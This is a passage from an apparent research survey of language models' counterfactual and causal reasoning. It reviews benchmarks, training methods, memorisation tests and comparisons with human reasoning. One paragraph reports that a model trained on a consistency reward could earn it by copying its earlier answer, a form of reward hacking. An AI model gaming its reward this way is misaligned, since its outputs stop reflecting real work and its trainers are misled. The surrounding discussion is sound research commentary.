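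Without the first run, the result could be 22, 23, 24, 100, 120, 140 or 160. The matching interventional question gives r as 6, so only the last two steps remain.

The observed result doesn't always determine r. If the program returned only the remainder after dividing the result by 4, and the run with x = 10 returned 0, then r could be 2 or 6, and the answer for x = 20 could be 2 or 0. A model has to give both answers to score an exact match, but it still gets partial credit under F1 if it gives only one.

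Models did much worse when they had to infer the hidden input. Vashishtha and colleagues report drops of 25% to 40% for strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025. On programs with while loops, which repeat some lines until a condition fails, most models that don't reason at length scored under 10% when they had to infer the hidden input, but could exceed 70% when told it.

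Some of the drop may come from having to find every possible answer. On simple if-else programs, o4-mini's F1 was 91.1 but its exact-match score was 76.2%, so it often found some of the right answers while missing others or adding wrong ones.

The researchers also wrote everyday word problems with a hidden quantity. In one, Ravi orders six catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount and an unknown service fee per tray, and the total is $353.88. The task is to work out what 11 trays would have cost. The six discounted trays come to $350.88 before fees, so the fee is $0.50 per tray, and 11 trays would have cost $648.78. GPT-4o solved 68.6% of such problems, compared with 93.1% when it was given the missing quantity.

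However, Ravi's problem can be solved without working out the fee. Every cost is per tray, so a solver can multiply $353.88 by 11/6 to get $648.78. The set also includes problems with a flat fee per order, where this shortcut doesn't work.

### Imitation or reinforcement learning

Vashishtha and colleagues then trained three small Qwen2.5 models on if-else programs in two ways. In imitation, the model learned to reproduce the written reasoning of a stronger model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. In reinforcement learning, it made 24 attempts at each problem and received a reward for exactly correct answers. The table shows exact-match scores on the kind of program used in training and on three new kinds.

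| Model | Training | If-else (trained) | Longer if-else | Three hidden inputs | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 5.3% | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| | Imitation | 44.4% | 32.0% | 20.7% | 2.4% |
| | Reinforcement | 20.2% | 39.6% | 25.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 11.8% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 2.7% |
| | Imitation | 53.2% | 34.7% | 21.6% | 2.2% |
| | Reinforcement | 55.2% | 39.3% | 35.9% | 10.5% |
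| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 13.9% | 28.2% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| | Imitation | 59.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| | Reinforcement | 67.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (the model imitated) | – | 69.1% | 77.9% | 47.9% | 63.1% |

Reinforcement learning did better than imitation on every new kind of program. Unlike imitation, it also carried over from code to the word problems, with larger gains for larger models. Before training, the three models solved 9%, 22% and 39% of the word problems.

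Vashishtha and colleagues write that imitation lowers accuracy on unfamiliar problems, but for code it did so only on while loops, where the two larger models lost 0.5 and 1.2 points. On the other new programs, imitation helped, though less than reinforcement learning. Accuracy on while loops stayed low with both methods. The best trained model scored 10.5%, compared with 63.1% for the model being imitated.

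The researchers also had o4-mini grade the written reasoning. Models trained with reinforcement learning received the highest grades for planning, which meant working backwards to the hidden input and then forwards to the new result. Their remaining errors were more often in the calculation.

These grades reflect one idea of good planning. The grader was told to give the lowest mark to a model that starts by trying values of the hidden input one after another. But trying each r from 2 to 8 and keeping those that fit the first run is a correct, if slow, way to do abduction. The formula in the first section also goes through every possible value of the background factors.

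The programs' content is nearly meaningless, since variable names like x and r have no familiar associations. The word problems use familiar things with invented numbers. Neither set contradicts common knowledge, so the gains show that models got better at calculation and abduction, not that memorized knowledge misleads them less.

### When reinforcement learning fails

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* reports that reinforcement learning did worse at every model size than training the model to give the answer directly, when models were trained and tested on counterfactual questions about the ten-variable graphs. Reinforcement learning did better on rungs 1 and 2 for models with at least 7 billion parameters.

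The likely reason is that the models almost never solved the counterfactual questions to begin with. This kind of reinforcement learning strengthens whatever distinguishes a model's successful attempts from its failures, so a problem on which every attempt fails teaches it nothing. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 24 attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)²⁴

For p = 5.3%, the smallest Qwen model's initial score on if-else programs, this is 73%. For p = 0.1%, it is about 2%. (The calculation assumes that all problems are equally hard for the model.)

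Training can make a model less likely to write out its reasoning. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model tried to calculate step by step but rarely succeeded. Afterwards, it often gave an answer without any calculation. The larger models learned to remove one or two variables at a time from the calculation, which was less error-prone than computing one huge sum.

Even when the answers improve, the written steps may not produce them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning (2026)* describes a test that cuts the reasoning short at different points and measures how much the predicted answer changes. If it hardly changes, the answer depended little on the missing steps. Rewarding models only for correct answers did not reliably make the steps affect the answer or make them easy to check. Adding rewards for these two properties improved both without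 lowering accuracy.

### Feedback on what did and did not happen

Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, trained a small Microsoft model, Phi-3 mini, on pairs of questions about what happened and what would have happened otherwise. In their invented puzzle, a host hands out sweets at a party. Anna is happy with at least 4 and Bill with at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill both are, or if he gets at least 10.

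Suppose Anna gets 5, Bill 7 and Dave 4. Dave is happy, but he would not have been if Anna had been unhappy, so her happiness was necessary for his. If Dave had received 11, her happiness would not have been necessary. To judge necessity, a model has to work out correctly, for the same party, both whether Dave is happy and whether he would have been if Anna had been unhappy. Hüyük and colleagues therefore count errors in these judgements as well as in single answers, and one of their training methods rewards pairs of answers that lead to the right judgement.

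In a problem about breast cancer treatment, training on both factual and counterfactual questions reduced errors more than training on factual questions alone. The untrained model got 23.6% of factual and 28.9% of counterfactual questions wrong. Training on factual questions alone reduced these error rates to 3.1% and 20.8%, while training on both kinds reduced them to 1.6% and 0.1%.

The harder test is whether the training carries over to other causes and effects. The table shows average error rates for single answers in three problems, about cancer treatment, power-line faults and school mathematics. The untrained model's error rate is set to 1, so a value above 1 means training made the model worse.

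| Causal link tested | Correct factual answers only | Correct answers of both kinds | Feedback on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same link as in training | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Same cause, new effect | 1.35 | 1.17 | 2.04 |
| New cause, same effect | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| A → C, after training on A → B and B → C | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| B → C, after training on A → B and A → C | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
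| A → B, after training on A → C and B → C | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

With a new effect, feedback on pairs doubled the errors, possibly because the model learned the rule for one outcome instead of a general way to trace consequences. In the puzzle, such a model would keep applying Dave's rule when asked about another guest. Part of the gain for a new cause may come from repetition, because the factual question about the effect is the same as in training.

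The puzzle is invented, and the other problems give their own rules, which don't contradict common knowledge. The puzzle gives the number of sweets everyone gets. As in the original coffee question, the model doesn't have to infer anything hidden, so success doesn't show that it can do abduction.

### Changing a question and changing it back

Training and testing usually require known answers. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a check that does without them, called double counterfactual consistency. The model has to:

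1. answer a question;
2. write a change to the question and answer the changed version;
3. write a second change that undoes the first, and answer again.

The check scores a model by the share of questions on which its first and third answers agree.

In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. Microsoft's Phi-4 correctly calculated that 25 were OLED. It then added a promotion that sold five more smart TVs while the total stayed at 40, which left 20 OLED TVs. When it removed the promotion, it got 25 again, so it passed.

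A model can fail the check even when all its answers are correct. In another problem, Phi-4 had to work out how many bouncy balls there were among 62 toys, and answered 14. It then raised the total to 70 and got 22. To undo this, it returned the total to 62 but also changed the number of stuffed animals from 8 to 6, so it got 16 instead of 14. Each answer is right for its question, but the third question should have kept the 8 stuffed animals.

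A consistent answer can also be wrong. In one problem, Randolph is 55, five years older than Sydney, and will reveal his age only if he is at least 63 years older than her. He won't, so the answer should be 0. Llama 3.2 3B wrongly treated 55 as at least 63 and answered 55. It passed the check because its third answer was also 55. The check doesn't assess the second answer, the only one about a changed situation, so a model that ignores both changes will also pass.

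When the check is used as a test, its results differ from accuracy scores. Most models had higher accuracy than consistency on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the reverse was true on CruxEval, which asks about short programs. Lin and colleagues take the GSM8K result as a sign of memorisation. That is possible, but to be consistent a model must also write two suitable changes, and it can fail to do so even if it solved the original problem by reasoning.

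At answer time, the model can repeat the procedure until its first and third answers agree, which took 3.97 attempts on average. Whether this helps depends on how agreement relates to being right. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability a, and its answers agree with probability g when the first is right and h when it is wrong. The accuracy of the answers that pass is:

a × g / (a × g + (1 − a) × h)

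If 60% of a model's answers are correct, and a check passes 35% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, then 84% of the answers that pass are correct. Only a quarter of answers pass, so the model needs about four attempts per question. If the check passes correct and wrong answers at the same rate, accuracy stays at 60%.

The method improved accuracy on GSM8K problems with an added condition, such as Randolph's, or an irrelevant fact. On problems with irrelevant facts, however, it helped Qwen models only without the worked examples in the prompt, which lowered their accuracy. On CruxEval programs with altered text, it helped Llama models but lowered accuracy for others. It brought little or no gain on the original GSM8K. The models used for comparison got only one attempt per question, so some of the improvement may come from trying again.

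Lin and colleagues also used agreement as a training reward, which led to slightly larger gains on the altered GSM8K problems. However, the model can earn this reward by copying its first answer, which it can see. The Llama model that answered 55 had trained for longer than usual. In its third answer, it reasoned that Randolph would reveal a random number but still repeated 55. Lin and colleagues recommend stopping the training early or hiding the first answer from the model while it works on the third.

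The problems are about familiar things such as televisions and toys, or about short programs. The altered versions may conflict with a solution the model has memorised, but they do not conflict with common knowledge about causes.

### Code when familiar words mislead

*Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) directly tests rules that conflict with a word's usual meaning, using the puzzle game Baba Is You, where the rules are blocks of text that the player can move. Under "wall is stop", walls block the player, but under "wall is you", the player controls the walls. Solving a level takes planning and is not a counterfactual question, but it does require following such stated rules.

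The researchers described 45 such situations in words and again in a code-like form. They took the probability of the move that fits the rules and subtracted the probability of the move that familiar meanings suggest. A positive number means the model gave the move that fits the rules a higher probability.

| Model family | Size in parameters | In words | In code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 0.155 | 0.018 |
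| Pythia | 12 billion | −0.112 | 0.180 |
| Qwen | 0.6 billion | 0.484 | 0.098 |
| Qwen | 32 billion | 0.089 | 0.252 |
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | −0.098 | 0.091 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | −0.183 | 0.290 |

Larger models did worse in words and better in code. Xu and colleagues attribute this to larger models' stronger associations, which they say code suppresses. The smallest models' high scores call for some caution, because a model with 160 million parameters is unlikely to understand the game. It may just favour certain directions, and with only 45 situations, those could be right more than half the time by chance.

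The second experiment had models solve whole levels, 45 with familiar rules and 45 with contradicted ones.

| Solver | Method | Familiar rules | Contradicted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Direct answer | 15.6% | 6.7% |
| | Chain of thought | 17.8% | 6.7% |
| | Program | 53.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Direct answer | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| | Chain of thought | 28.9% | 20.0% |
| | Program | 62.2% | 53.3% |
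| Gemini 3 Pro | Moves, after reasoning | 62.2% | 13.3% |
| | Program | 71.1% | 31.1% |
| People | After a tutorial video | 95.6% | 82.2% |

Chain of thought helped Qwen but not Llama on contradicted rules. Writing a program helped all three models on both kinds of level, but it didn't consistently narrow the gap between the two kinds. The gap shrank from 49 to 40 points for Gemini and grew from 9 to 27 for Llama. Programs may therefore help mainly with planning. On CLadder, too, writing code helped GPT-4o about equally whatever the variables were called.

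Xu and colleagues got the best results by also training the model to set familiar meanings aside. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 600 pairs of examples, each pair showing the same map under opposite rules, such as "wall is stop" and "wall is pass". For each rule, the model had to write a program that simulates the game, and separate planning software then used the program to search for a solution. Since the map didn't change within a pair, the model had to use the rule to write the right program.

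After training on these pairs, the system solved 34 of the levels with contradicted rules (75.6%), compared with 27 (60.0%) after ordinary training on the same task. The difference is about one and a half standard errors, so it needs confirmation on a larger set. The same design would suit counterfactual questions. For example, a story about a short night's sleep could appear once with the rule that lost sleep muddles thinking and once with the opposite rule, so that a model could not get both right from memory.

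## Do models reason or repeat memorised associations?

A right answer to a causal question could come from either reasoning or recall, unless the question comes in two versions with opposite rules. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjecture that language models always rely on recall, repeating causal statements from their training text with no causal understanding of their own.

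### The causal parrots argument

The theorem in the first section shows that data from one rung of the ladder almost never determine the answers on higher rungs. A language model learns only from observed text, which seems to confine it to rung 1, yet it often answers causal questions correctly.

Zečević and colleagues point out that text is unusual data because it reports the results of other people's causal research. A scientist who wants to know how altitude affects temperature has to collect measurements and make assumptions about them, whereas a language model can read the answer in an encyclopaedia article. To the model, the article's statement is an ordinary observation, a string of words that tends to follow a certain question, but its content belongs on rung 2.

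They make this precise with two causal models, one of which describes the other. The first is about countries, and three fair coin flips decide E₁, E₂ and E₃:

- X = E₁ and E₃. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich (E₃) and a chance factor E₁ is present.
- Y = E₂ and E₃. It wins many Nobel prizes if it is rich and a chance factor E₂ is present.

In the first model, a quarter of all countries win many prizes. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, half win many prizes, because all of those countries are rich. Forcing every country to eat a lot of chocolate would leave the overall share at a quarter. The second model has a single variable, whose value is the causal graph of the first. Anyone who observes that value learns that chocolate has no effect on prizes, and can predict the result of forcing countries to eat it without running an experiment. On this view, a sentence such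 as "wealth explains both" is an observation from the second model.

According to the conjecture, a language model gives the right causal answer only if the training text contained the fact and repeating it minimised the training error. Proving this would require identifying where the facts in the training text came from, showing that repeating them was the best strategy in training, and showing that models do repeat them. Zečević and colleagues consider the first two steps nearly impossible and test only the third. But a model that reasoned would also state correct causal facts, so high scores could not have confirmed the conjecture. The scores were mixed. GPT-3 and two other early models often failed to reproduce well-known causal graphs, so if they were repeating memorised facts, they did so unreliably.

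### What would count against it

If the conjecture is literally true, models should fail whenever the training text cannot have contained the answer. Some of the researchers' own questions meet this condition. Twenty are about chains of letters, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. Another 15 are about short chains of real things, made-up words such as "quab" and "wahrg", or both. The table shows the number of correct answers with a plain prompt.

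| Model | Letters (20) | Real things (5) | Made-up words (6) | Mixed (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Luminous | 10 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 20 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

GPT-4 made no mistakes on questions that used letters or made-up words, and it almost certainly hadn't read whether quab causes wahrg. This is weak evidence of reasoning, because someone guessing would get all six yes-or-no questions right one time in 64, and Zečević and colleagues note that GPT-4 may have trained on an earlier version of the letter chains. Larger tests provide more evidence. GPT-5.5 correctly answered most of CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with the right prompt, correctly answered most of CounterBench's questions about made-up events. Each of those questions supplies its own rules and facts, so a model can't answer it just by recalling causal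 facts.

A defender of the conjecture can reply that the models memorised the pattern, since many texts explain that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. They probably did, but a pattern that works for any names and chains of any length is a rule of inference, and most people would call applying such a rule reasoning. Worked examples raised GPT-3's score from 9 to 20 correct letter chains. Zečević and colleagues similarly worry that the model may only have mirrored the reasoning it was shown, but GPT-4 needed no examples.

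Counterfactual questions are also harder to answer by repetition than general causal ones. An encyclopaedia can include the fact that smoking causes lung cancer, but not whether a particular invented patient would have stayed healthy without smoking. Answering that requires combining the general fact with the details of the case. The conjecture covers rung 2 facts. Zečević and colleagues see no difficulty in extending it to rung 3, but a model that only repeats stored sentences would need far more of them there.

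### Three meanings of memorisation

Much of the disagreement arises because "memorised" can mean that a model has stored the test question, the causal fact behind it, or a method for solving questions of that type.

| What the model stored | Example | What to expect | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test item | A CRASS question with its answer | Lower accuracy on new items that are otherwise alike | Questions written after training |
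| The causal fact | Smoking causes lung cancer | Higher accuracy on facts that the training text states often; errors when the premise contradicts them | Counts of statements in the training text; contradicted links |
| A solution method | Change one fact, then recompute its effects | Equal accuracy on new items and new facts; errors where the method doesn't apply | Familiar tasks under changed rules; made-up names; paired factual and counterfactual questions |

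The Tübingen pairs show why memorising a test dataset needs to be distinguished from learning the same facts elsewhere. The dataset contains 108 pairs of variables, and the task is to say which variable in each pair causes the other. For example, altitude affects temperature. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 part of the data table, and it filled in 61% of the rest. GPT-4 had evidently seen the table, but it could also have learned about altitude and temperature from any geography book, so its answer to that pair may not have come from the table.

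Zečević and colleagues add that the official answers are partly educated guesses. One pair consists of the protein content of a cow's milk and the week in which someone measured it, and it is unclear what a correct answer about this pair shows.

How widely a method works matters more than whether the model has stored it, since pupils also learn long division from a book. Comparing two percentages and looking for the word "increase" solves many CLadder questions, but this method fails whenever the answer depends on the causal graph.

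### How often the training text states a cause

If models store causal facts, they should know best the ones they have read most often. Checking this requires the training text, which most developers keep secret. Feng and colleagues therefore used OLMo and BLOOM, two models of about 7 billion parameters whose training text is public. (A later version of the study appeared in 2025 as *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*.)

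Researchers counted phrases of the form "A causes B" in training text. OLMo's training text contains "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. They then asked the models whether A causes B and whether B causes A, grouped the causal links by frequency, and compared the groups' average accuracy. The rank correlations between frequency and accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.95.

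Those figures overstate how well frequency predicts a single answer, because averaging hides the differences within each group. Often-stated links may also be easier for other reasons, such as being more clear-cut. An experiment with invented links avoids this second problem. Feng and colleagues made up 100 links between things such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted statements of them into ordinary documents 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, and trained OLMo further on those documents. Accuracy rose at every step, though four values would fall into increasing order by chance one time in 24. When they also inserted reversed or negated statements, OLMo tended to become less confident of the correct link.

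So repetition does strengthen a model's memory of a causal fact. But a model or a person could answer the question about blaonge only from memory. The experiment therefore shows that OLMo stores causal facts, without showing that it can only recall them.

Another part of the same study gives evidence of something beyond recall. Causal links can depend on circumstances, as flooding depends on both the rain and the drains, so the researchers had GPT-4o write short scenarios that strengthen or weaken each of 100 well-known links. A model using recall alone would give the same answer every time, but Llama 3 8B affirmed 66% of the links without a scenario, 85% with a strengthening one and 10% with a weakening one. For OLMo, the figures were 90%, 95% and 62%, so its answers depended more on stored facts.

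### Questions from later news

The surest way to prevent a model from having memorised the test questions is to write them after its training has ended. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with CausalProbe-2024 in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They distinguish "level-1" reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge from the model's parameters or the prompt, from "level-2" reasoning, which can also derive new causal knowledge. They suspect that models are capable only of level-1 reasoning.

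The questions come from BBC and *Guardian* articles published between January and April 2024, after the four tested models' training data ended (August 2023 or earlier). GPT-3.5 Turbo turned the articles into multiple-choice questions, each with a short background passage. The easy version imitates older causal questions. The hard version uses the same articles, but its wrong options are invented cause-and-effect pairs. Each version has 3,461 questions. They ask for the cause or effect of an event, so they test causal judgement in general, not counterfactual reasoning.

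| Test | Origin of the text | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Before 2011 | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE | Before 2020 | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet | Written by ChatGPT | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe, easy | News from 2024 | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| CausalProbe, hard | News from 2024 | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

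Every model scored lowest on the new questions. Chi and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on causal knowledge from training, and write that accuracy falls steadily as the tests get newer. CausalNet is an exception, because three of the four models did better on it than on the older e-CARE.

New questions can be harder for reasons unrelated to their age. The easy and hard versions of CausalProbe are equally new, but their scores differ by 5 to 7 points purely because of how GPT-3.5 wrote the options. The gap between e-CARE and the easy version is only slightly larger, at 6 to 10 points. CausalProbe's questions also require reading a passage, whereas a COPA item is a sentence or two. The number of options also affects scores, since a model that answers half the questions correctly and picks at random on the rest would score 75% on COPA, which has two options, but 62.5% on a test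 with four.

Faulty questions seem to explain few of the models' errors. Each of 260 hard questions went to three volunteers, and at least two of the three gave the official answer on 232. On those 232, Claude 3 Opus scored 73.3%, about 4 points higher than on the full set, while LLaMA 2 scored 2 points lower. During recruitment, all 17 candidates answered the same 20 hard questions and averaged 87%. People can evidently solve most of the hard questions, although some candidates may have remembered the news.

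In a third version, up to four options can be correct. The models often missed some of the correct ones, but Claude 3 Opus avoided every false option on about 85% of the questions and GPT-3.5 on about 75%. A model that picked whatever sounded plausible would probably have chosen false options more often.

Chi and colleagues also tried to confirm that the models had not seen the text, using Min-K% Prob, a method that looks at the words a model finds least predictable. Unlike familiar text, unfamiliar text should contain a few very surprising words. For the least predictable 10% of words, LLaMA 3's average surprise (negative log probability) was 16.6 on COPA, 14.5 on e-CARE, 11.3 on CausalNet, and 9.0 and 9.7 on the two CausalProbe versions. Chi and colleagues treat low values as a sign that the model has not seen the text, but by the method's logic they suggest familiarity.

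That doesn't mean LLaMA 3, whose training data end in 2023, was trained on news from 2024. Text by GPT-3.5 may be easier to predict, so the method can't compare such different kinds of writing. The publication dates are much better evidence, though they rule out only training on the exact articles. As Chi and colleagues acknowledge, the training data may describe similar events. The dates also don't help with models whose training data extend past April 2024.

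A cleaner test would have the same writer produce questions from articles published before and after the model's training ended. Romanou and colleagues came close to this in 2023. Feng and colleagues report that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse in that study on events after January 2022 than on earlier ones. But a model that was trained on no text about an event has stored neither the question nor the event's causes, so even this comparison can't distinguish the first two kinds of memorisation.

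### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Even a model that has memorised neither the question nor the fact may know only a narrow version of the method. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested for this by changing the rules of 11 familiar tasks. They call the changed tasks counterfactual, in the looser sense distinguished in the first section.

One task is adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9. To add 27 and 62, one starts with the right-hand column, where 7 + 2 makes nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so the answer is 100. A model that adds in base 10 instead answers 89, which isn't a valid number in base 9. Other tasks involve a version of the programming language Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

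A model might fail because it hasn't understood the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added an easier question to each task, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20).

The leading models of the time, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, beat chance on most of the changed tasks but did consistently and substantially worse than on the familiar ones. The researchers conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules. People would probably also make more mistakes in base 9, because they have practised base 10 since childhood, so a drop in performance alone doesn't rule out that a model knows the general method.

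Those models are now several generations old. Later ones perform much better under some changes. GPT-5.5, for example, loses no accuracy on CLadder when the links are invented. Other changes still cause trouble, such as the contradicted rules that Gemini 3 Pro struggled with in the puzzle game from the last section.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, compare a language model's factual answers with its counterfactual ones. If it reasons from one causal model, the two sets should be consistent. To measure this consistency, they use two quantities that Pearl defined. Here x and y mean that X and Y occurred, and x′ and y′ mean that they did not.

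- **Probability of necessity**, PN = P(y′_x′ | x, y). Among cases where both occurred, how often would Y have failed to occur without X?
- **Probability of sufficiency**, PS = P(y_x | x′, y′). Among cases where neither occurred, how often would Y have occurred with X?

Hüyük and colleagues relied on the same idea of necessity in their puzzle about sweets. González and Nori's simplest example uses the rule that a number is divisible by 6 if it is divisible by both 2 and 3. X is divisibility by 3 and Y is divisibility by 6. The numbers from 1 to 400 divide up like this:

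| | Divisible by 6 | Not divisible by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 3 | 66 | 67 |
| Not divisible by 3 | 0 | 267 |

Of the numbers up to 400, 66 are divisible by both 3 and 6. If these were not divisible by 3, none would be divisible by 6, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 66/66 = 1. Another 267 numbers are divisible by neither 3 nor 6. If these were divisible by 3, the even ones would also be divisible by 6. There are 200 even numbers up to 400, and 66 of them are already divisible by 6, so 134 of the 267 are even. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is therefore 134/267, or about 0.50.

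GPT-4's answers implied a probability of necessity (PN) of 0.984 and a probability of sufficiency (PS) of 0.505, both almost exactly right. GPT-3.5 was nearly perfect on direct questions about divisibility but got more than a quarter of the counterfactual ones wrong. Its skill seems to have depended on seeing the question in its usual form, which is common in text. On two harder problems, about whether the sum of three numbers is even and about sharing out 20 sweets, none of the models (GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) matched the true values of both PN and PS.

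The divisibility questions, though, have an impossible premise, since nothing could make 10 divisible by 3. They make sense only if the solver treats the two conditions as if each could be changed separately. A model that answers no because the premise is impossible gets every even number wrong, even if its arithmetic is correct.

PN also magnifies small errors. When X can only help Y and never prevent it, as here, the formula is:

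PN = (P(y) − P(y | do(x′))) / P(x, y)

In the example, P(y) and P(x, y) are both 66/400 = 0.165, and P(y | do(x′)) is 0, so PN is 1. Suppose a model wrongly answers yes to 5% of the questions in which a number loses its divisibility by 3. PN then falls to (0.165 − 0.05)/0.165, or about 0.70. With 20% errors, the formula gives −0.21, which is not a valid probability. González and Nori count this sensitivity as an advantage, because a low error rate can hide a poor grasp of which conditions are necessary. But it can also make a model with 95% correct answers look as if it had misunderstood the rule.

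### People are sensitive to content too

If a model's accuracy changes with the wording, many of these tests treat that as a sign that the model isn't really reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, checked whether people would pass the same test. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenes with two possible endings. One scene reads, "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets", and the possible endings are "warmer" and "colder". The official answer is "colder", since the soup isn't on the stove. The task is to predict ordinary events, not to answer counterfactual questions.

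| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 61% |
| People | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |

People's accuracy varied greatly with details that should make no difference. For example, 79% correctly chose "colder" when the scene was about coffee on the table, but fewer than 1% did when it was about stew. People were also better at working out directions relative to a distant city than to a nearby painting. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when the same question came up again, so carelessness doesn't explain the variation.

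The models had trouble in similar places to people. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, Gemma 4 12B's results correlated with people's at 0.89. By the standard that critics apply to language models, people don't reason either. A drop on unfamiliar or misleading content therefore doesn't by itself show that a model differs from people. Tests of content effects need to give people the same questions.

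However, some of the human "errors" may be sensible readings. When a story mentions a stove just after a stew, readers can easily assume that the stew will be heated. The stew is also never described as hot, and a cold stew on a table won't get colder. When fewer than 1% of people choose the official answer, the rest have probably understood the scene differently from its author.

Studdiford and Lupyan also identified which of the models' attention heads (the parts of a transformer that look up earlier words) reacted most to the things in a scene, such as a painting or a mountain, and which reacted most to the relation between them, such as north or south. Switching off the first kind in Gemma 4 12B quickly made its answers less like people's. Switching off the second kind had less effect than switching off heads at random. Accuracy followed the same pattern, so the model relied on content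 for its correct answers as well as its human-like mistakes.

The researchers infer that people, too, rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning. People and models make similar mistakes, which makes this plausible, but the evidence is indirect because two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. The results are also harder to extend to the strongest models, which made fewer mistakes than people and resembled them less. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that those models have learned better patterns rather than more abstract ones, but they did not examine the internal workings of GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-R1.
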